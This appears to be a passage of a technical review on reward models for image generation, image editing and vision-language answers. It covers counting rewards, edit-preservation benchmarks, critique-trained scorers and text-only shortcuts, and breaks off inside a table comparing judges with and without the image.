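The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry loss for one image with two captions. The main difference is that CLIP's wrong numbers were random, so a caption might say "eight dogs" for a photograph of five, whereas a model can't reject a wrong TallyQA caption by roughly estimating the number of objects.

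The table shows counting accuracy in percent. A dash means that Su and colleagues didn't report a score.

| Model | CV-Bench count | CountBench | MJ-Bench counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2B, original | 60.4 | 82.8 | – |
| Qwen3-2B, preference pairs only | 59.0 | 82.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-2B, with question answering | 67.7 | 87.2 | – |
| Qwen3-2B, with CrossPairs | 71.7 | 90.2 | 75.0 |
| SmolVLM2, original | 62.6 | 69.7 | – |
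| SmolVLM2, preference pairs only | 59.3 | 70.5 | – |
| SmolVLM2, with CrossPairs | 65.5 | 70.3 | – |

With CrossPairs, the 2-billion-parameter scorer did slightly better than the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CV-Bench and over 4 points better on CountBench. The scorer's image encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained more information about counts than the original model used. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that the information is lost after the encoder.

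SmolVLM2 improved by 6 points on CV-Bench but not on CountBench, so the benefit depends on the model. Even Qwen3-2B chose the wrong caption for more than a quarter of CV-Bench items.

Some of the gain on CV-Bench could come from the captions alone. If photographs with two cups are more common than photographs with three, "two cups" is right more often than "three cups" in pairs that contain both. A scorer could learn to favour the smaller number without using the image, which would help on any test with the same imbalance. Such a preference cannot explain the 8.9-point rise in accuracy on MJ-Bench, where both images have the same prompt.

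Su and colleagues always trained on the whole mixture and didn't test the TallyQA pairs separately, so it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the captions whose count is off by one. Training on numbers in another form also seems to help, since the question-answering version scored 8.7 points higher on CV-Bench than training on preferences alone.

### Rewards that count with a detector

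Another option is to count with an object detector instead of the learned scorer. GenEval, the benchmark used in several of the experiments above, runs a detector on the image and checks the result against fixed rules. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for image generators, can use these checks as its reward. If the prompt asks for four stop signs, the detector has to find four. The image gets no extra credit for being sharp or well lit, so the generator can't use polish to make up for a wrong count.

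A reward that only checks for an exact match gives every wrong count the same score. If the prompt asks for four signs, the reward doesn't increase when the generator goes from drawing nine to drawing five. *Visual-CoG* (2025) uses an exponential function that penalises larger errors more. A simple function of this kind, e^(−error), would give the picture with five signs 0.37 and the one with nine signs 0.007. *Visual-CoG* also adds a separate reward model's score for the whole image, so the reward doesn't depend on the detector alone. *D2D* (2025) turns a detector into a differentiable critic, so gradients from the count can guide the generator directly.

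When a prompt asks for more than about ten objects, any counting reward has fewer correct images to choose from, because generators rarely draw the right number. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for between 12 and 30 objects, and people who didn't know the requested number counted the results. Only 4% of the images had the right count, and the typical image had between 4.5 and 8.5 objects regardless of the number requested. The best of the five generators tested, Qwen-Image, was right 21% of the time. At a 4% success rate, a set of 16 independent candidates would contain no correct image about half the time, so even a perfect reward model would often have no correct image to select.

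Stable Diffusion can draw large groups of the right size if it gets the number as something other than a word. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid of the right number of objects, 59% of the images had the requested count. They could also read the requested number from the model's encoding of the prompt. But nothing they tried, including fine-tuning on images with known counts, made the number word reliably control the size of a large group. This resembles what Pang and colleagues found in VLMs, which encode the quantity from both the picture and the number word but don't connect the two.

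The detectors are also unreliable for large groups because they miss objects in dense crowds. For one generator, people found more objects when the prompt asked for 25 than when it asked for 12, while the detector Grounding DINO found fewer. RL with that detector would have rewarded the wrong change. Human counts are also noisy: two people counting objects in the same crowded generated images agreed exactly on only 50% to 82% of them, even though they clicked on every object. Annotators who compare two images in under ten seconds are unlikely to notice that one has 13 cups and the other 14.

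Partial credit introduces another way to hack the reward. Yue and Vance calculated that a generator that always drew sixteen objects would have an average relative error of 0.27 on requests for 12 to 30 objects. A simulated generator that loosely followed the requested number had an error between 0.25 and 0.38. A reward based on relative error could therefore favour a generator that ignores the number. To detect this, Yue and Vance kept the starting noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether larger requests produced more objects.

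### More cups than plates

Numerical relations also include comparisons such as "more cups than plates", but evidence on how reward models handle them is missing. Each counting item from CV-Bench and CountBench covers only one kind of object. *CompareBench* (2025) includes a task on comparing quantities, but it tests VLMs that answer questions, not scalar reward models.

It is hard to predict how well a scalar model would judge a prompt such as "more cups than plates". In the pooling illustration, if a picture had five cups, three plates and the same background, the cups would have a share of 0.56 and the plates 0.33. That difference is much larger than the one between seven signs and eight, so the picture's vector might show which group is bigger even if it doesn't show the exact counts. The text would be harder, because "more cups than plates" and "more plates than cups" contain the same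 words. A good test would use both captions and a matching picture for each, as Winoground does.

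## Judging image edits across regions

An editing instruction describes only the part of the picture that should change. The source image determines everything else about the right result.

When the instruction is to remove the woman outside the car and keep everything else intact, a scorer has to check that she is gone, judge whether the area where she stood looks real, and compare the rest of the image with the source. Editing is the strictest test of cross-region consistency because the scorer must compare regions across two images, and unwanted changes could be anywhere.

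The requirements also conflict. An editor can preserve everything by returning the source image unchanged, but then it hasn't made the edit. If it redraws the whole street without the woman, it does what the user asked but may lose the car. A scalar score has to set how heavily a missed edit counts relative to a damaged background.

### What EditReward learns from its ratings

*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a scalar ranking model for edits. The model runs the source image, the instruction and the edited image through a 7-billion-parameter VLM. Like HPSv3, it predicts a mean score and a spread. It does this separately for instruction following and visual quality, then averages the two means.

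The training data started from 9,557 source images with instructions. Six editors produced candidate results. For each instruction, trained annotators rated seven of these results from 1 to 4 on both dimensions. The ratings yielded more than 200,000 preference pairs.

The annotators did consider the background. Their guidelines define instruction following as accuracy, completeness and "exclusivity", the absence of changes nobody asked for. But one rating covers all three. An editor that removes only half of the woman and one that removes her but repaints the street could both get a 2, so the model learns that both results are bad but not where the fault is.

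Wu and colleagues examined cases where EditReward disagreed strongly with people and found two recurring biases. It gave inflated scores to very bright or saturated pictures, another instance of the polish problem. It also sometimes gave high scores to edits that succeeded locally but substantially altered the background. One such edit scored about 3.5 out of 4 despite a badly distorted background. The paper gives no rate for either failure, so it is unclear how common they are.

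Low resolution could contribute to missed details. EditReward shrinks its training images to about 448 by 448 pixels, so a 30-pixel reflection in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide becomes about 7 pixels wide.

The ranking loss may leave out the reasons for a preference, but it worked much better for EditReward than training the model to predict the ratings directly. On GenAI-Bench, an older set of human comparisons where guessing gives 26%, the model scored 64.0% with the ranking loss and 49.6% when trained to predict ratings.

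### Two benchmarks with one name

Two benchmarks are called EditReward-Bench. The one by Wu and colleagues has 500 groups of edits, and a model gets credit for a group only if it ranks every pair in it correctly. On this benchmark, the best version of EditReward scored 38.4% and GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 37.8%, a difference of about three groups.

*EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other EditReward-Bench, the one that matters for joint reward modeling. The paper on joint reward modeling credits the wrong team in its introduction, but its figures for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro match those in *EditScore*. Two experts discussed each set of five edits and ranked them in tiers, separately for following the prompt, preserving the unedited regions and overall quality. These rankings gave 944, 890 and 1,238 pairs, respectively. From here on,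 EditReward-Bench means this benchmark.

General-purpose VLMs were less accurate at judging preservation than at judging prompt following. GPT-5 chose correctly in 77.7% of the prompt-following pairs and 66.9% of the preservation pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 70.3% and 56.0%. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 43.5% on preservation, which Luo and colleagues describe as worse than chance.

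Ties probably explain much of that last result. Each model rated one edit at a time, and the benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the preferred edit gets a strictly higher rating. A judge that rates both edits equally in a quarter of the pairs and ranks 80% of the rest correctly scores 60%. Luo and colleagues also trained their own judge, EditScore, which writes its reasoning and then a rating. Averaging four of its ratings raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 59.1% to 72.0% on preservation. Averaging reduces noise but also breaks ties. Continuous scores almost never tie, so scalar reward models have an advantage on this benchmark.

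The other main test is Multimodal RewardBench 2, which Hu and colleagues released in December 2025 to evaluate reward models on interleaved text and images. *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses its image-editing part, which has one subset with a single source image per task and another with several. The proprietary models also scored each edit alone, so the results don't show how well GPT-5 would do if it saw both candidates together.

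### Learning to write a critique, then not writing it

In joint reward modeling (JRM), Yang and colleagues add the information that EditReward's ratings leave out. They gave GPT-5 the source image, the instruction, the edited image and the human rating, and asked it to justify the rating. GPT-5 had to draw a box around each edited region, discuss the boxes one by one, and comment separately on the whole picture, including whether the edit had preserved the background. It also wrote a critique of visual quality from the edited image alone. This produced 200,000 training examples with critiques.

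The scorer uses Qwen3-VL-8B as its backbone. A learned token at the end of the input collects information from both images and the instruction, and its final vector is h. A small head turns h into a score for instruction following and a score for visual quality. During training, the same backbone also learns to reproduce GPT-5's critiques. With x for the two images, c for the instruction and y for the critique, the language loss is

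language loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x, c)

and the total is

total loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × language loss

with α set to 0.7. The ranking loss is the one from HPSv3.

Suppose a critique of an edit reads "the car has turned grey". If the model gives the word "grey" a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6 to the language loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. To reach 0.9, the model has to encode the colour of the car in the edited image, and to predict "turned" it also has to encode the colour in the source. A preference label for the same edit would record only that people liked another edit better. They might have preferred the other one because the car stayed blue, the street looked sharper or the woman's shadow was gone.

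When scoring an edit, JRM switches off its language head and computes the score from h without generating text, so it runs as fast as an ordinary scalar model.

### How much the critiques add

Yang and colleagues tested four variations on JRM. One dropped the language loss. Another replaced the critiques with short, neutral captions describing the two images and the main change. A third shuffled the critiques so that each was paired with the wrong edit. In the fourth, GPT-5 wrote the critiques without seeing the human rating.

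The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show how much the editor OmniGen2 improved on the editing benchmarks GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench after reinforcement learning with each scorer. A dash means there is no reported result.

| Scorer | EditReward-Bench, overall | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | GEdit-Bench gain | ImgEdit-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | – | – |
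| EditReward | 79.2 | 65.7 | +0.77 | +0.19 |
| JRM, ranking loss only | 79.2 | 65.2 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| JRM, captions | 82.3 | 67.1 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| JRM, mismatched critiques | 68.3 | 59.2 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| JRM, critiques without the rating | 84.0 | 68.2 | – | – |
| JRM, full version | 85.1 | 69.3 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

On EditReward-Bench, JRM leads GPT-5 by 9.6 points, and its ranking-only version leads by 3.7. So a scalar model trained without any language loss could already match human choices between edits better than GPT-5 did, at least when GPT-5 rated each edit alone. The critiques account for the other 5.9 points of JRM's lead, or about 73 of the 1,238 pairs, and they add 4.1 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

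Some of the lead over GPT-5 may come from overlap between the training data and the benchmark. EditReward's training data, which JRM reuses, include 606 instructions from GEdit-Bench and 737 from ImgEdit-Bench, about 14% of the total. Luo and colleagues drew on the same two collections for EditReward-Bench, and five of the six editing models that produced the training images also supplied images for the benchmark. Wu and colleagues checked their data for overlap with three older benchmarks, but not with EditReward-Bench. The scalar models may therefore have trained on the same source images and instructions as the test.

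This overlap can't easily explain the gap between JRM and its ranking-only version, since both had the same data. In the controls, captions alone account for 3.1 of the gap's 5.9 points, although they contain no judgement of quality. Practice at describing both images and naming the change apparently helps a model compare them. Critiques without the rating account for 4.8 points, so GPT-5's knowledge of the human verdict contributes little. The remaining 1.1 points amount to about 14 pairs and could be due to chance.

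The full critiques beat captions by 2.8 points, which is the best measure of what evaluation adds to description. But the critiques are also longer, contain boxes and comment on the background, so we can't tell whether the model benefits from reading judgements or just from more detailed text about the right parts of the picture. A fairer comparison would use equally long descriptions with the same boxes.

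The mismatched critiques lowered accuracy by 11 points compared with no language loss. This rules out the idea that any fluent text would help by acting as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training labels too closely. The drop is not evidence of a larger benefit from correct critiques, because the shuffled text taught the model to describe faults that weren't there.

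The exact language weight doesn't seem to matter much. Accuracy on EditReward-Bench rose with the weight up to 0.7, where it reached 85.1%, then fell to 84.7% at 0.9. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.9, reaching 70.9%.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also tested whether JRM outperforms EditReward only because it has a newer backbone. They retrained JRM on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which EditReward also uses. It scored 83.7% on EditReward-Bench, against 79.2% for EditReward, and 68.4% against 65.7% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, so JRM keeps most of its improvement with the older backbone. The training still differed in other ways (JRM trained for ten passes through the data and EditReward for two), but the ranking-only version of JRM did no better than EditReward despite its newer backbone.

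A single vector and a small head reached 85.1%, so the readout didn't limit performance on many of these edits. The improvement came from new training data and a new objective, introduced together, which gave the model more information about each edit.

### What effective rank measures

Yang and colleagues argue that without critiques the representation collapses onto shallow features, and that the language loss prevents this. As evidence, they use the effective rank of the vectors inside the backbone, a rough measure of how many directions the vectors spread over.

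To compute it, stack the vectors for many edits into a matrix and find its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, which give the extent of the spread in each direction. Divide each one by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp( −Σ_i p_i log p_i )

The effective rank is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and 1 if a single direction has the entire share. Three directions with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an effective rank of 2.8 rather than 3, because the smaller directions count for less.

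On the same set of OmniGen2 edits, the effective rank was 46.9 for the ranking-only model, 78.7 for the caption-trained model and 91.8 for JRM. The 78.7 doesn't match the entropy of 4.10 listed beside it, for which the formula would give 60.5. The formula reproduces the other two figures exactly. With either value, the order of the models is the same as for accuracy.

But three models in the same order are weak evidence that higher rank causes better judgement. A model that learns to write varied text about images will probably spread its vectors out whether or not that helps it score the images. Random vectors would have a very high effective rank and be useless. And a direction that barely affects the effective rank could encode the one fact that decides a comparison, such as whether the car changed colour.

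Yang and colleagues don't report the rank for the model given mismatched critiques. If it was also high, that model's poor accuracy would show that high rank alone doesn't help. They also measured isotropy, or how evenly the vectors spread. It was slightly higher with captions than with the full critiques (0.122 against 0.120), even though captions gave lower accuracy.

They also switched the language head back on and passed its criticisms to an editor for a second attempt. OmniGen2 edits that had started below 3 on an automatic quality score gained 2.39 points on average, compared with 0.44 for all those that had started below 7. These gains could mean that h contains usable information about specific faults, but a second attempt at an unusually bad edit will tend to be better even without feedback, and they did not compare the results with those of editors that simply tried again. Across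 GEdit-Bench, the procedure raised OmniGen2's score from 6.42 to 6.78 and that of the stronger Qwen-Image-Edit only from 7.56 to 7.60.

### Gains in reinforcement learning

With JRM as the reward, reinforcement learning raised OmniGen2's score from 6.42 to 7.42 on GEdit-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, and from 3.44 to 3.94 on ImgEdit-Bench. Three repeated runs gave average gains of 0.95 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. JRM's advantage over the ranking-only reward is modest on GEdit-Bench, about 0.13 points, and clearer on ImgEdit-Bench, where its gain was roughly twice as large. JRM improved a stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, by only 0.12 and 0.08.

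GPT-4.1 gave smaller gains as a reward, 0.45 and 0.26, but those figures come from experiments by Luo and colleagues with a slightly different starting score. Their results also suggest that a reward should not be judged by its accuracy alone. They trained two versions of EditScore on the same edits, one with ratings from GPT-4.1 and one with ratings from GPT-5. The two were almost equally accurate (63.7% and 63.8%), but the version trained on GPT-4.1's ratings produced the better editor, even when GPT-5 did the final evaluation. Its scores were more spread out, which gave the editor a stronger signal about which attempts to imitate.

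These gains are weak evidence that the edits preserved the rest of the image. Long and colleagues, who report the same baseline runs, name GPT-4.1 as the evaluator on both editing benchmarks. On EditReward-Bench, GPT-4.1 identified the better-preserved edit in only 60.2% of pairs, so an editing model could alter the background and lose few points.

### The missing consistency score

The 890 preservation pairs in EditReward-Bench test the judgement that scalar models supposedly get wrong, but Yang and colleagues leave the preservation column blank for both EditReward and JRM. The guidelines for EditReward's annotators explicitly cover unrequested changes, so Long and colleagues go too far in saying that it can't have a consistency score because its human ratings "focus solely on instruction adherence". Neither model has a separate output for preservation, but researchers could still check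 how often the instruction-following score favours the better-preserved edit.

The remaining evidence is indirect. JRM beats EditReward by 2.2 points on the prompt-following pairs and by 5.9 points overall, so much of its advantage may lie in preservation or visual quality. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, it gains 3.1 points for edits with one source image and 5.6 for edits with several, which require more comparison between images. Both results fit the idea that critiques teach a scalar model to compare regions, but they don't isolate that ability, because an edit can win a comparison for many other reasons.

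### Marking the regions before scoring

Long and colleagues, some of whom also worked on JRM, used a more direct method in which the model locates the edit while it scores. SpatialReward, their generative reward model for editing (a text-to-image scorer has the same name), predicts a box around each edited object, writes an assessment that refers to the boxes and the whole image, and then rates instruction following and consistency separately. In another pass, it receives only the edited image and rates its naturalness and artifacts.

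Larger models produced the training examples. One drew the boxes, and others wrote the assessments and ratings with those regions marked. SpatialReward first learned from 260,000 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on 7,000 difficult ones, with Gemini 3.0 Flash checking its answers.

SpatialReward scores 67.2% for consistency on EditReward-Bench, about three pairs ahead of GPT-5 at 66.9%. The 8-billion-parameter EditScore model scores 59.4% with a single rating. With averaged ratings and no boxes, EditScore reaches 72.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 73.5% for the largest one. The boxes have therefore not yet produced the best result on the judgement they are meant to help with, though if ties explain part of EditScore's improvement, averaging might also improve SpatialReward.

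Boxes seem to improve overall accuracy. A version of SpatialReward without them scored 74.3%. Predicting boxes raised this to 76.1%, and referring back to them in the written assessment raised it to 77.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 80.3%, still below JRM's 85.1%, even though JRM generates no text when it scores. The comparison is imperfect because JRM learned from human ratings and SpatialReward learned from ratings by other models.

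Edits with several parts give more reason to judge images region by region. Long and colleagues built MER-Bench from instructions with two to five operations each, and gave credit only for ranking a whole group correctly. Gemini 3.0 Flash led with 50.8%, while SpatialReward scored 48.3%, EditReward 44.8% and GPT-5 42.3%. EditReward and SpatialReward both scored 53.8% on general edits. On edits to people's pose or clothing, EditReward fell to 33.1% and SpatialReward to 43.7%. On fine details such as expressions and skin texture, they scored 38.7% and 45.3%. EditReward therefore falls behind SpatialReward when the change is to a person, rather than on complicated edits in general. JRM has no reported score on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether critiques during training would close the gap.

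SpatialReward's final reward also shows how the exchange rate between a missed edit and a damaged background works. All its ratings run from 0 to 25. The model combines instruction following and consistency as

S = 0.6 × instruction following + 0.4 × consistency

and then combines S with the average quality rating Q:

reward = S^0.8 × Q^0.2

An edit that removes the woman perfectly, preserves nothing else and looks flawless gets ratings of 25, 0 and 25, so S is 15 and the reward is 16.6. Returning the source unchanged gets ratings of 0, 25 and 25, and a reward of 12.0. An older rule, which uses the lower of the two ratings in place of S, would give both results 0. Long and colleagues found that the softer rule, which uses S, agreed better with people (80.3% against about 77%) and let the editor keep improving for longer. However, it lets an editor get two thirds of the maximum reward while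 losing the whole background.

### Does the scorer look at the source?

Long and colleagues attribute missed inconsistencies to what they call attention collapse. In a baseline without boxes, most of the attention to the source image fell on a few tokens that seemed to carry little information. The entropy of that attention averaged 2.88, against 5.71 in SpatialReward. If the figures use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 18 tokens in the baseline and 302 in SpatialReward.

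This is a plausible mechanism, but attention has the same weakness as effective rank. A model that attended only to the car would have low attention entropy and might still detect the colour change. The baseline was also a judge that writes its assessments, so the measurement doesn't show that scalar models fail to use the source.

A version of the shared-image test could check this directly. It would use the same instruction and the same edited picture, with the grey car, but score the picture against two sources: the original with the blue car and a copy with the car recoloured grey. The score should be higher with the grey source, because then the edit preserved the car. The edited picture is the same both times, so its visual quality can't explain a difference between the scores. A scorer that makes little use of the source would give nearly the same score both times.

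### Listing the differences

A reward model can also be trained to list every difference between two images and base its score on that list. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that turn a picture of a chart, table or vector graphic into code. A program renders the code, and the model compares the result with the original picture. For each difference, it outputs the type, location, severity and a description of what is wrong.

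The severities add up to a total D, and the reward for the match is

reward = 1 − D / (largest D in the batch)

with an extra point if the code runs at all. An attempt with two errors of severity 3 and 1 has D = 4. If the worst attempt in the batch has a total of 8, the reward is 0.5. If the worst total is 4, the same attempt gets 0. That is workable in reinforcement learning, which mainly compares attempts with one another, but the number can't serve as a fixed threshold for quality.

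In one example, the image encoder DINO gave a similarity score above 0.99 to a chart with mistakes in its colour bar, its axis and the positions of its bubbles, while Visual-ERM listed each mistake. An encoder trained to recognise the same content despite small shifts is unlikely to detect a misplaced bubble, even though the shift changes the data.

The list helped less as a training reward than that example suggests. Reinforcement learning with DINO similarity as the reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average chart score from 69.6 to 76.1, and Visual-ERM raised it to 78.0. VinciCoder's score rose from 67.4 to 72.5 with DINO and to 77.5 with Visual-ERM. In both cases the list added half or less of the improvement, since a crude similarity score produced the rest on its own.

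Liu and colleagues have an easier task than a scorer of photo edits, because every difference from the original chart is an error. When the instruction is to remove the woman, her absence is the largest difference between the two images and the only one that should be there. A scorer that lists the differences in a photo edit would have to separate the changes the user requested from the others, and decide whether the street now visible where she stood is part of the request or something the editor invented.

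## Reward models that score answers without using the image

Developers also use scalar reward models to score vision-language models' answers. The reward model receives an image, a question about it and an answer, and returns a number. Both answers in a preference pair share the same image and question, so one can score higher because of its wording but not because of how polished the image looks.

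CrossPairs, which pair one image with two captions, have the same weakness. If the wording usually shows which caption won, a model can lower the Bradley-Terry loss without learning to check the captions against the image.

### Three datasets, nine tests

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how much this happens. They replaced the language head of InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, with a linear reward head. They then trained the head, the language model and the layer that connects it to the image encoder, and kept the encoder frozen. They did this separately for three preference datasets:

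- VLFeedback has about 79,000 training instructions with four answers each, and GPT-4V supplied the preferences.
- POVID has about 16,000 instructions. Its makers took a standard answer and inserted hallucinations, claims about things the image doesn't show, to create the rejected answer.
- RLHF-V has about 5,000 instructions. People corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected versions are the preferred ones.

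The table gives each model's preference accuracy, in percent, on held-out pairs from all three datasets. Guessing gives 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models average 91.4% on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID gets every POVID pair right and does slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

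Dataset size doesn't explain the differences. When Li, Wen and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 instructions, the average for the model trained on it fell only from 79.3% to 78.8% on the other two datasets. The model trained on all of POVID averaged 53.9%. But the three datasets also differ in who chose the preferred answers and by what standard, so the table alone doesn't show that the models neglect the image.

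### Taking the image away

The more decisive experiment removed the image during training, testing or both, and tested each model on the dataset it had trained on.

| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

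A reward model that never receives the image scores 1.2 points lower than one that does. The text alone is therefore almost enough to identify the preferred answer in these datasets, even though the questions are about pictures.

The model in the last row was trained with images but loses only 2.8 points when they are removed, so most of what it learned also works without them. This doesn't prove that the model ignores images when it has them, since the text and the image could both support the same verdict.

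Some of what a model learns from text is useful rather than a shortcut. A clear, well-reasoned answer is usually better than a muddled one whatever the picture shows, and *BaseReward* (2025) reports that preference data without images help to train multimodal reward models. But the text-only models did poorly on the two datasets they hadn't trained on, so much of what they had learned was specific to one dataset.

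### The trace left by a hallucination

Such a pattern can come from preference data like POVID's, in which the rejected answers contain inserted hallucinations that often describe something the question didn't ask about.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the mug?" and the standard answer is "The mug is black." The version with a hallucination might be "The mug is black, and a silver spoon lies beside it." The second answer is worse because there is no spoon in the image. A reward model could detect the error by checking the image for a spoon. It could also learn to reject answers that add unrequested details, which works on nearly every pair without using the image.

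The rule fails when the unrequested detail is true. If the picture shows a black mug with a silver spoon beside it, the rule picks the wrong answer, "The mug is red", over the correct one, "The mug is black, and a silver spoon lies beside it". Li, Wen and colleagues tried a similar change, slightly rewording both answers in a POVID example. Neither the text-only model nor the one with images scored the better answer higher.

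Answer length explains only part of this. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Ignoring ties, a model that always chose the shorter answer would score about 68% on POVID and 32% on RLHF-V. This difference could help explain why training on POVID transfers so badly to RLHF-V, but 68% is far below the 99.5% the text-only model reached. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so removing this obvious bias didn't remove the shortcut.

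### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Li, Wen and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) to measure how much a model depends on text-only patterns. They trained a text-only version of the model on the same dataset and ran it on a test set from a different dataset. SFD is the original model's accuracy on the test pairs that the text-only version gets right, minus its accuracy on the pairs that the text-only version gets wrong.

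Suppose the twin gets 240 of 400 pairs right and 160 wrong. The model with images gets 204 of the 240 right (85%) and 72 of the 160 (45%). Its SFD is therefore 40 points, although its overall accuracy of 69% looks respectable. A model that made the same choices as its twin would have an SFD of 100. If its mistakes were unrelated to the twin's, the SFD would be about 0.

SFD averaged 39.5 points across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, ranging from 14.2 to 57.5. The models given images did consistently worse on the pairs where text-only patterns failed.

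Some of that gap would probably appear even in a model that used the image well. The pairs that the twin gets wrong include ambiguous and mislabelled ones, which are hard for any model. The two models also start from the same weights and train on the same pairs, so they are likely to share some mistakes regardless of the missing image. A useful baseline would split the test set using a second copy of the model that does receive images. If the text-only twin predicted the model's mistakes almost as well as that second copy did, the image would be contributing very little.

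### More weight for pairs that the text can't settle

The remedy uses the twin during training. Both models process every pair, one with the image and one without. Let L_main be the Bradley-Terry loss of the model with the image and L_text the loss of its twin. The pair's weight is

weight = L_text / (L_text + L_main)

and the main model trains on weight × L_main. The training algorithm treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.

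Suppose the main model ranks two pairs correctly by 1 point each, so its loss on each pair is 0.31. In the first pair, an inserted spoon reveals the answer, and the twin ranks the pair correctly by 3 points, for a loss of 0.05. The pair's weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.31), or about 0.13. The twin ranks the second pair incorrectly by 1 point, for a loss of 1.31, so that pair's weight is 0.81. The second pair therefore counts about six times as much as the first.

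Favouring every pair that the twin gets wrong would also favour bad labels. The formula limits the weight of mislabelled pairs because the main model tends to get them wrong too. If both models are wrong by 1 point, the weight falls to 0.5.

Li, Wen and colleagues also give the weight an interpretation in terms of information. Let ρ be the share of the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the text and that the image then removes. On average, the weight should be about

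1 / (2 − ρ)

which is 0.5 if the image adds nothing and 1 if it settles the question. Individual pairs can fall below 0.5, as the one with the spoon does.

The reweighted models averaged 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets, up from 68.1%, and 90.2% on their own datasets, down from 91.4%. SFD fell for all six combinations. On unfamiliar data, InternVL2 improved by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters, 6.8 with 4 billion and 10.4 with 8 billion. Training the twin takes extra computation, but developers can discard it afterwards, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than before.

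The reward models also became better at best-of-n selection. For each question in three benchmarks, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers, a reward model selected one, and GPT-4o graded it. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests for hallucinations. For MMHal-V, GPT-4o also received the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
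| None (InternVL2-8B alone) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons, though some gains were small. The standard model trained on POVID had perfect preference accuracy on its own test set, but on LLaVA-Bench the answers it chose scored 3.7 points lower than InternVL2-8B's answers without selection. The standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5 points. A developer who checked only held-out pairs from the training dataset would have expected both models to help.

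### Which input becomes the shortcut

These models learn to reward wording, much as image scorers learn to reward polish. Both shortcuts depend on features that differ between the two options, because a feature that both options share can't by itself predict which one won. *DynaCF* (2026) describes how reward models for plain text, which have no image to neglect, also pick up cues such as length, formatting and confident phrasing. Reward models generally seem to rely on whichever part of the input predicts the label most easily, and noticing an unrequested detail is easier than checking the image for a spoon.

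Li, Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to images containing far more detail than sentences, which makes their useful features harder to learn. They tested this by letting the model divide each image into more sub-images, which made small details easier to read. Models trained on POVID and RLHF-V then did better on unfamiliar datasets. But going from six sub-images to twelve barely reduced SFD, so making details easier to read doesn't solve the problem on its own.

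Reweighting gets better results from the same pairs, with the same frozen encoder and kind of linear head, so neither the encoder nor the head can be the main limit on these models. The problem is that the data let a model score answers without using the image, and the objective does not penalize this.

### Newer judges

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) repeated the image-removal test on VLMs that choose the better of two answers. They call these judges "nearly blind to images". Removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy by less than 3 points on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and by less than 5 on VL-RewardBench.

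The raw drops make the judges look blinder than they are, because some of them were not far above chance to begin with. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning changes VLMs, proposes a correction:

share kept = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

Without the image, a model kept 83% of its accuracy on one benchmark in that paper and 85% on another, but after subtracting chance, the figures are 27% and 66%. The table applies the formula to three of Zou and colleagues' judges, taking chance as 50%.

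| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with / without image | Share kept | VL-RewardBench, with / without image | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
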